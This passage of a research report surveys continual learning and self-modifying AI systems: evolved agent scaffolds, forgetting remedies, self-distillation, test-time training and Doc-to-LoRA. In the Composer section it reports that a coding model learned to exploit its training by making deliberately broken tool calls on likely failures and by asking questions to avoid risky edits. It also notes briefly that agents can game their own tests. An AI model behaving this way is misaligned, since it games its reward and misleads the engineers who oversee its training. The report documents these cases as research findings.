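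To test the hypothesis, Lin and colleagues varied the number of improvement steps from 1 to 12, with ten attempts in each. Haiku's score rose throughout, with a substantial gain from the first step. Larger evolvers also did better than smaller ones. However, twelve steps on one benchmark is very little data on which to base a scaling law. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) also found that a bigger budget helps, although coding agents that managed the search themselves could stop before using all of it.

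*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, casts doubt on the result about larger evolvers. Seven models wrote changes for the same solvers on three benchmarks, and the best and worst writers were never more than 3.1 points apart. On one task, a small model with 9 billion weights and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly the same instructions, and both sets raised the solver's score from 0.67 to 1.

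The DGM's developers expect self-improvement to build on itself, with better coding agents making better changes to themselves and so producing still better agents. If a weak model's changes are about as useful as a strong one's, this process would accelerate much less. But in the DGM's own comparison, progress tapered off when the original agent wrote every change, which suggests that better agents do make better changes. Both results may be right, because the follow-up mostly involved written skills, and redesigning a working program is probably harder than writing a page of advice. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of change directly.

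The same experiment also measured how much different solvers gained:

| Solver | SWE-bench, before | Gain (points) | SkillsBench, before | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 |
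| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 |

Models of middling ability usually gained the most. The weakest models often failed to open the relevant instructions, or opened them but gradually stopped following them. Lin and colleagues suggest the strongest models had little left to gain. That may be true of SWE-bench, but Opus 4.6 failed about three quarters of SkillsBench, a collection of tasks from many fields, and still gained less than six points. It opened its instructions in 96% of attempts and mostly followed them, so the obstacle was probably the difficulty of the tasks.

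### Three readings of a higher score

A higher score after self-modification can come from a new ability, better use of an old one, overfitting to the benchmark, or all three.

Fitting to the benchmark is the easiest to detect, by testing the agent on something else. The DGM gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot exercises it used to choose agents, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. The best of many candidates on a small test is usually partly lucky, and with 50 exercises chance alone can easily move a score by seven points. Notes can fit a benchmark too. One of the AppWorld prompts that Zhang and colleagues print has a "strategy" for organising files by date that puts files from March in a folder called Rome and files from April in one called Santorini, which is presumably the answer to one particular task. An agent can also inflate its score by gaming its own tests.

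Other gains clearly reflect more than fitting to a benchmark. The DGM agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved there. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. The improved scaffold also worked with models not used in its evolution. It raised the SWE-bench score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

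The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is strong evidence that the scaffold made better use of an ability the model already had. The model's weights never changed in the experiment, so it could already fix these bugs, but the original agent's clumsy tools made that harder. Line-by-line editing and repeated attempts solved this problem. Most of EvoLib's gain in mathematics has the same explanation, since repeated attempts without a library produced most of it.

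ACE's playbook is a better candidate for something new, because a few lines of advice could not replace it. But much of its detail is about how particular apps behave. That knowledge is useful, and a new employee picks up the same kind in the first month, but it would not help a system review contracts.

None of these experiments showed a frozen system getting better at learning unrelated tasks, as the imaginary System B did, but few of them tested for this. EvoLib comes closest, because its skills can become parts of later skills, and a long chain of these would be evidence against Byrnes's view. Researchers could look for such a chain by letting a library grow for months, then removing its earliest entries and counting how many later ones stop working.

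### Passing notes from one model to the next

Perhaps none of this matters much in practice. Defenders of prosaic continual learning, which would rely on notes instead of weight updates, point out that companies replace their models every few months anyway. Each new model would start with the previous model's notes, tidy them and continue from there.

They support this with some rough arithmetic. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of lasting notes after each, the other half will fill up in

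500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of notes a day would take 500 days to fill 500,000 tokens of context. By then, a new model may be available that can express the same lessons in fewer words or already knows some of them from training. The agent could also move most details into files that it opens only when it needs them. If new models arrived every hour instead of months apart, this arrangement would be hard to distinguish from continual learning in the weights.

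Giving every customer a model with its own weights also has a practical drawback. When a better model came out, each customer would have to repeat the training, whereas they could move a folder of notes to the new model the same day.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a fair account of both sides. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine may not need to learn the way a brain does. On the other hand, a model with notes resembles a patient who can't form new memories and relies on a diary. The patient can use the diary to keep their life in order, but it doesn't change what they can understand when they read it. This is close to Byrnes's argument that new concepts need new weights.

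Defenders of the prosaic view largely accept this. They think notes can give a model the right information, but they expect gains in intelligence to come only from the next training run. They compare this to people, who go on learning throughout adulthood without becoming better at abstract reasoning. Measurements also suggest that the larger gains come from training. In the follow-up to A-Evolve, the weakest of three solvers with its most helpful evolver still scored at least 18.6 points below the strongest with its least helpful one, on every benchmark. The DGM took two weeks to bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% on SWE-bench, and Opus 4.6 later scored 74.2% before any evolution. The scaffolds and task samples differ, but the gap is large.

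So the prosaic view offers a plausible route to AI that can learn a job, which Patel found missing in 2025. It doesn't offer a way for a deployed model to keep gaining general abilities by itself, because a company has to train a new model for each increase in intelligence. The claim that notes will remain useful to a new model also needs testing. The DGM's scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the older model it had evolved with, which is encouraging, but that scaffold consisted of general programming aids. A year of notes about one company's billing system would be a harder test, since some would describe mistakes the new model no longer makes.

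## Updating weights without losing old abilities

A company could keep training the model it has already deployed instead of passing notes from one model to the next. The imaginary billing firm did this once, on day 27, when an engineer paid for a LoRA adapter trained on the month's patches. If the weights changed every day, the model could add new ideas to those already in its weights, which Byrnes says a frozen model can't do. But an ordinary training step only lowers the loss on the current examples, and it can damage any other ability that depends on the same weights.

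### One weight and two tasks

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where A's loss is zero. The network then trains on B alone, with a step size of 0.25:

| Steps on B | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| many | −1 | 4 | 0 |

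Task B's examples contain no information about task A, so nothing in the training stops the loss on A from rising. It goes from 0 to 4, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is a penalty of strength k for leaving w = 1. Training then minimises (w + 1)² + k(w − 1)², and the lowest point is at

w = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

If k is 1, w ends at 0 and both losses are 1. If k is 3, w ends at 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Every value of k gives a compromise that solves neither task. Mixing A's examples back into the training (replay) does no better here, because training on k examples of A for each example of B gives the same formula for w. Adding a second weight, v, solves the problem. If the network uses w for A and w + v for B, leaving w at 1 and training v to −2 brings both losses to zero. This requires a way to identify the current task.

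A real network has billions of weights, and often many settings of them would do well on both tasks. Training on B alone does nothing to steer the weights toward one of those settings, so the remedies are meant to do that.

Replay is popular and effective, but it gets harder as a model gains experience. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that the old material to rehearse keeps growing, and that a modern model has gone through many rounds of training that all need protecting. Penalising changes to the model requires less data. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, while other methods penalise changes in the model's outputs. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined an approximate form of replay with an output penalty,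 on models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. With a weak penalty, the models learned as much as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced new learning.

Adapters are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Their size limits how much new knowledge they can hold. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with LoRA, a type of adapter, forgot less than fully trained models but also learned less.

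### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old abilities but get worse at acquiring new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it has a different cause from forgetting. A common type of unit outputs max(0, wx). If w is −1 and every input x is positive, the output is always 0. A small change in w doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training can't change w.

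*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can lose their ability to learn as training continues. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, but the networks went from up to 88% accuracy on early tasks to doing no better than a simple linear model by the 2,000th. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant. Continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values could prevent the decline, and a penalty on large weights also helped.

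Those networks were small and worked with images or a robot. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary table. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

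The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights didn't get worse until the seventh, after about 280 billion tokens. The largest model at first learned Vietnamese faster as it trained, but it too eventually began to decline. Larger models trained for longer before declining, but doubling the number of weights less than doubled the amount of training before the decline began. Plasticity loss also occurred without abrupt switches between languages.

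Most deployed systems are far from this problem. A firm that trained on a million tokens a day would need more than 700 years to reach 280 billion. A service that trained on two billion tokens every five hours would reach it in a month, but its model would probably be much larger, and nobody has measured where the decline would begin at that size.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues' own method limits forgetting by changing very few weights. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one middle layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but here both are weights learned in training. For each token, the layer does four lookups, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and uses the values of those slots in its calculation.

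Training only the slots that a new fact uses isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because some of those slots also do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore has four steps:

1. Run the new text through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Compare the counts with slot use in 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.
3. Choose the slots that are busy now but rarely used otherwise.
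4. Train the values in those slots and leave every other weight alone.

The score for choosing slots comes from document search, where it picks out the words that are distinctive of one document. A slot's share of the current lookups is multiplied by

log(1,001 / (number of ordinary batches that use it + 1))

Suppose slot X accounts for 2% of the current lookups and appears in 999 of the ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00002. Slot Y accounts for 0.5% of the lookups but appears in nine of the ordinary batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.023. The method trains Y and leaves X unchanged, although X gets four times as many lookups.

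The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. Training 500 slots at each step was enough to learn the facts, and some needed only 25.

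That is a very large difference, but the test only involved facts, which a system could look up in its notes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to help agents get better at tasks like coding, where looking up past episodes is less useful, but they haven't tested that. The method also needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to already trained models and again found little forgetting, while full training badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

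### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The source of the training examples matters too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training on a model's own current output is called on-policy training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights using reinforcement learning, and dozens more using supervised learning, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old abilities. The supervised models had lost many of theirs, and the gap was widest for mathematics.

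Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p₀(y) that the original model gives to each answer y with the probabilities p(y) after training:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the person who wrote the training examples always used the one that the model finds less natural. The numbers are invented:

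| | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| After supervised training | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.93 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning kept the original model's preference between the correct answers, while supervised training reversed it and so moved the model much further from its starting point.

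In a small network that had to label digits as odd or even, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much weaker predictors, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the small network's original behaviour. The network forgot even less after supervised training on those labels than after reinforcement learning, so forgetting less doesn't depend on having a reward. They then compared four training methods on the science questions. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

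Later work supports part of this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind a model's old abilities, though the model learned the new task more slowly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analysed a simplified case mathematically. In that setting, supervised training on new data alone eventually gives the old behaviour zero probability, whereas reinforcement learning with a suitable penalty barely disturbs it, provided the old and new behaviours are very different.

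The KL rule itself is less well supported. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a biomedical one. Each combination of model and task had only six results, so this is weak evidence either way. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) raises the more basic objection that staying close to the original model on the new task protects an old task only if the two involve similar data. To be sure of protecting the old task, one would have to limit how much the model's behaviour changes on it, which normally requires the old data.

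On-policy learning also has a drawback for a system meant to keep gaining abilities, because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model never solves a problem, a reward for success has no effect. Staying close to the model's existing behavior protects old abilities, but may therefore make really unfamiliar things harder to learn, and that is the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.

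### Self-distillation

A model can often solve a problem once it has seen a worked example. Self-distillation uses this to train a model on its own answers without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have one model play two roles, which they call student and teacher:

1. The student gets a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher gets the same question along with an expert's example answer.
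3. For each token the student wrote, the program compares the probabilities that the two assign to every possible next token.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

On a set of tool-use tasks, the model was right 42% of the time without an example and 100% with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a supervised model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each of three skills and measured old abilities as the average score on six benchmarks:

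| New skill | Before | Supervised | Self-distillation | Old abilities: before | Supervised | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more than supervised models and forgot almost nothing. When trained on all three skills in turn, the self-distilled model kept each of them, while the supervised model lost each skill as it moved on to the next.

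Self-distillation also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were not in its original training data. It then got 89% of the detailed questions completely right, compared with 80% after supervised training and 91% for a model given the right article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after supervised training. The model could therefore use the new facts in ways it hadn't practised, though this is still far from learning a new field.

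Shenfeld and colleagues report several limits. The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and takes four times as long. It did worse than supervised training on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak at learning from examples to be a useful teacher, but it did better by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. Students sometimes wrote "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because they were copying a teacher that had one. Training became unstable when the teacher was updated to match the student immediately instead of gradually. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes a theoretical problem with a related method. If answers closer to the student's own would achieve the same success rate as the teacher's, the student changes more than it needs to and, if the KL rule holds, forgets more.

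The bigger limit is that the teacher can pass on only what the model can learn from an example in its context. Self-distillation turns in-context learning into lasting learning, so it can't by itself overcome the weaknesses that CL-bench found. But unlike notes, it could help the model learn from examples it couldn't have used before, because each new teacher starts with the ideas already in the weights. Repeating this many times could build new concepts on earlier ones. The experiment didn't test this, because its three skills were unrelated. People also chose the examples, and a stronger model wrote some of them.

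### Eight methods under the same conditions

Researchers usually test notes, supervised training and reinforcement learning in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) ran eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, through a series of stages. Write R(i, j) for the score on stage j after learning from stages 1 to i, and R(0, j) for the score of the original model. The main measures are averages of two differences:

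backward transfer: R(last, j) − R(j, j)

forward transfer: R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)

If a model scored 60 on finance just after training on it and 45 after training on all the tasks, finance contributes −15 to backward transfer, and the negative value indicates forgetting. If its biology score rose from 30 to 34 before it had trained on any biology, biology contributes +4 to forward transfer. A system gaining general capability would have positive forward transfer on tasks unlike the ones it had practised.

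Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, change only prompts and notes. Four others are supervised fine-tuning, a version of self-distillation, the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, and SDPO, which combines reinforcement learning with self-distillation. The last two compress context. Cartridges trains a small block of stored context for each stage and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while In-place TTT, a form of test-time training, updates some weights as the model reads.

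The model learned three new subjects in order, tool use, finance and then biology, from 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE had a milder version of the same problem. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects. Context compression mostly left scores about the same or lowered them.

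The model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without forgetting those that hadn't. GEPA learned the most, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the best of the methods that update weights, and it kept the unchanged facts.

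But many of these "changes" were only formatting edits, so the researchers cleaned the data and gave credit for partly correct answers. The large losses on unchanged facts then disappeared for self-distillation and SDPO. Supervised training and self-distillation did not teach the model the new facts, but they did not damage the old ones either. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last stage, while the untrained model in the SDPO comparison scored 0.17. These results partly support the finding that some methods fail to teach new facts, but the more alarming finding, that they corrupt old ones, seems to come mostly from bad data. The original test also had only 50 unchanged facts, so GEPA's fall from 0.32 to 0.26 amounts to three questions.

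Self-distillation's failure here seems to conflict with its 89% score on the 2025 disasters, but the training in this case was much lighter, at about 16 steps per stage. The teacher was also the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student back towards its old beliefs.

One task had a weak signal that shifted over time. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in chronological order. GRPO got worse because the outcomes were so noisy that it often rewarded bad predictions. ACE learned to fit past years but not future ones. GEPA wrote generic advice about reading financial reports. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by then only one future year was left, with 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6%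 of the time, so this result is weak evidence of improvement.

In a simulated Gmail, each step depended on a change the agent had made in the step before. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. Notes in the form of an ACE playbook worked well here, raising a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a larger model's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%, but the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

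No method did well everywhere, and the researchers conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, which seems right. The billing firm could use a note to record that amounts are in cents, but a new skill that must survive later learning may belong in the weights. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. Except for part of the Gmail test, all the tests used one small model without its reasoning mode. Small models often make poor use of notes, so a leading model might do far better with GEPA or ACE. The longest series had only six stages, which is very few for judging whether learning could continue for years.

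### Updates every five hours

Cursor already updates a widely used model this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a coding agent, on what its users do. The researchers collect billions of tokens of interactions and turn users' responses into rewards. They then adjust all the model's weights, run tests to catch anything that has got worse, and release the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. Because the cycle is so short, the answers used for training come from the current version or a very recent one, which keeps the training on-policy or nearly so.

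In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are useful gains in coding, which Composer already did, and Jackson and colleagues don't report whether it improved at anything else. Their earlier work on the autocomplete model Tab had a similar result. According to Cursor, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

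Composer's updates are persistent, but they aren't self-modification as defined earlier, because Cursor decides which interactions to use, what counts as a good outcome, which tests a new version must pass and whether to release it. Users supply the feedback by working. Composer affects its own training only through its outputs, but it still learned to exploit two loopholes. Cursor used to discard any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the training.

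If nobody had been watching, Composer would have kept editing less and less without losing reward. Frequent updates make such problems spread faster, but Jackson and colleagues argue that they are also easier to spot with real users than in a simulation.

Cursor is now exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These would be closer to what Patel wanted, an employee who learns on the job, but they would have much less feedback to learn from. Even with all its users combined, Cursor's feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches, and a firm like the one with the billing software might accept only a few dozen patches a month.

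## Architectures that keep learning while they run

Cursor trains and tests each new version of Composer before users get it. Some researchers instead make learning part of the network's normal operation, so certain weights change as the model reads. Most of these designs discard the changes when the text ends.

### Fast and slow weights

The idea of giving a network both slow and fast weights dates from the 1980s. Slow weights stay fixed after training, while fast weights change with each new input. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a slow network that sets the weights of a fast one. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces several current designs back to that work.

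In a simple version the fast weights form a matrix, W, that serves as a memory. For each token the slow weights produce a key k and a value v, as in attention. Instead of adding the pair to a cache, the network changes W so that multiplying it by the key gives something closer to the value. The loss and the gradient step are

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Suppose W starts as all zeros, η is 1, and the first token has k = (1, 0) and v = (2, 4). The memory predicts (0, 0), so the error is (−2, −4). The step changes the rows of W to (2, 0) and (4, 0), and Wk is now (2, 4), which equals v.

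The second token has k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2.2, 0.4). Another step changes the rows to (2.6, 0.8) and (2.8, −1.6). The memory now gives the right value for the second key, but it gives (2.6, 2.8) for the first instead of (2, 4). Storing the second pair damaged the first because the two keys overlap, which is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. A second key of (0, 1) would have done no damage, but a 2 × 2 matrix has room for only two keys that don't overlap. A KV cache would keep every pair exactly, but it would grow with every token.

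Some large models already use layers built on this rule. Tandon and colleagues cite Kimi Linear, which uses a version that also lets old contents fade. These layers reduce the computation needed to process long texts, and their memory resets with each new text.

### Training on the text as it arrives

Tandon and colleagues' own method, TTT-E2E, uses a much larger memory and the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on them, so it can retain older information only in its changed weights. The method updates only the part that comes after attention in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second such part that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training.

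Updating an ordinarily trained model while it runs hardly works. In a small test of models without attention layers, the updated model predicted text only slightly better than one that never updated. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without being updated, and such weights may be a poor starting point for further learning.

For example, suppose a network predicts a × w, where a is a slow weight and w is a fast one that starts at 0. The right answer is 1 in half of all documents and −1 in the rest. Before any update the network predicts 0 whatever a is, so ordinary training doesn't favor any value of a. In a document where the answer is 1, one step of size 0.25 on the squared error ½(aw − 1)² brings w to 0.25a and the prediction to 0.25a². The network now predicts 0.25 if a is 1, and the right answer of 1 if a is 2.

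TTT-E2E therefore chooses starting weights by how well the model does once it has begun updating. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model through a text, updating the fast weights along the way.
2. Average its prediction losses over the whole text.
3. Work out how a small change to each starting weight would have affected that average, including its effect on all the updates.
4. Adjust the starting weights.

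In the small test, this made the model perform almost as well as one with full attention. However, step 3 requires computing gradients of gradients, which made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted the text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it read 2.7 times as fast. The updates don't explain all of the improvement in prediction, because the model was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only need to suit the tokens at hand.

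The updates matter in longer texts, though. When a 24-layer model updated only one or three layers, it fell behind full attention as texts got longer. Updating six layers let it keep up, and updating twelve did no better than six.

The method loses details. When the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of other text, the model found it 5% of the time, while a model with full attention found it 86% of the time. They compare this to remembering the ideas in a lecture but not the lecturer's first word. This kind of memory might suit an agent learning how a company works, but the agent would still need to keep details such as account numbers in a file.

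The fast weights go back to their starting values for each new document, but a company could save them instead. In a model with 760 million weights, 88 million are fast. At 16 bits each, they take up 176 MB, however much the model has read. Saving them would avoid Patel's problem of a context that keeps growing over years of work, although doing so for a million users would take 176 terabytes. The experiments didn't test whether a model that kept its fast weights for months would keep improving. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that learned from its own video, which improved much more when its weights weren't reset.

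Test-time training can also help with a single hard problem. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier problems related to each question and trained on them by reinforcement learning. This is much closer to gaining a skill than remembering a long book is, but AlphaProof trained for one question at a time.

### Titans and Hope

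Titans, a design from Google, uses a small network as its memory instead of a matrix. It stores surprising events more strongly, much as the matrix rule changes nothing when the memory already predicts the right value. *Titans* (2025) describes three ways to attach this memory to a model and reports that it works with texts of more than 2 million tokens. But surprise is an imperfect guide to what is worth keeping, because a page of random digits is surprising throughout, like the television static that fails the test for open-endedness.

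An independent reconstruction, *Titans Revisited* (2025), tested the design on language, recommendations and forecasting. The memory made up for information that the model lost when it processed text in chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen wasn't enough for meaningful learning during use. A company that wanted to add such a memory to a finished model would therefore probably have to train the rest of the network to use it.

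In *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers describe an ordinary transformer as having parts that update at two extreme rates. Attention takes in every new token at once, while the weights never change after training. Their prototype, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at rates in between. Block i changes once every Cᵢ tokens, using all the gradients since its last update:

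θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × (sum of gradients over the last Cᵢ tokens)

Suppose one block updates every 100 tokens, a second every 1,000 and a third every 10,000. After 10,000 tokens about a new project, the first block has changed 100 times, the second 10 times and the third once. If the first block has lost something about an older project, the third may still have it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the first block can recover what it lost, because training links the blocks' starting values. The third block eventually changes too, so this design probably delays forgetting more than it prevents it.

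Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that generates its own learning targets, step sizes and rates of forgetting from the text. Behrouz and colleagues call this self-modifying. Under this report's definition, it would be self-modification only if the changes lasted into later sessions.

The most relevant experiment used a variant of Hope that keeps ordinary attention, made by converting Llama 3 models and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in its context. Ordinary in-context learning did much worse with two languages than with one. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the score ordinary in-context learning achieved on each language separately. Converted models with 3 and 8 billion weights also did better than elastic weight consolidation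 at learning new categories of text in stages.

The researchers trained the full version of Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Its results depended on the kind of test:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense, average (1.3 billion weights) | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
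| Recalling details from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Removing Hope's multi-speed blocks lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions only from 58.1% to 57.3%, so the blocks add little on ordinary benchmarks. Hope scored 100% on simple tracking tasks that a transformer mostly failed, such as telling whether a string contains an even number of ones. A fixed number of layers makes such tasks difficult, so Hope avoids one of the limits in Byrnes's argument. After fine-tuning, Hope could combine facts scattered across 10 million tokens, but without fine-tuning its performance could drop sharply.

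Behrouz and colleagues say they haven't solved catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM Think something similar, and added that people trust today's models partly because their weights don't change.

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained TTT-E2E, Titans or Hope at the size of a leading model. Companies may have tried privately.

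### Turning a document into an adapter

The billing firm's adapter took a month of patches and a training run. Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, produces one from a document in under a second. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. Normally this means generating practice questions and running many gradient steps for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce the result directly:

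1. The frozen model reads the document.
2. The hypernetwork takes the model's internal results from each layer and outputs two small matrices, A and B.
3. The program replaces each target weight matrix W with W + αBA, where α is a scaling factor.
4. The model answers questions without the document in its context.

The hypernetwork has 309 million weights. It learned from about 3.2 million texts by reducing the KL divergence between the model's answers when given the document and its answers when using the adapter. Training took about five days on eight H200 chips. Each new model needs its own hypernetwork.

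With Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scored 82.5% as high on a standard reading test as it did with the passage in its prompt. On a sample of 100 questions, Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% after less than a tenth of a second per passage, while ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions reached 65% and took more than ten minutes. On longer documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% on one test but only about half on two others. The researchers also tried models with 4 and 7 billion weights. The larger, Mistral 7B, did hardly better on long documents with the method than with no document at all, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

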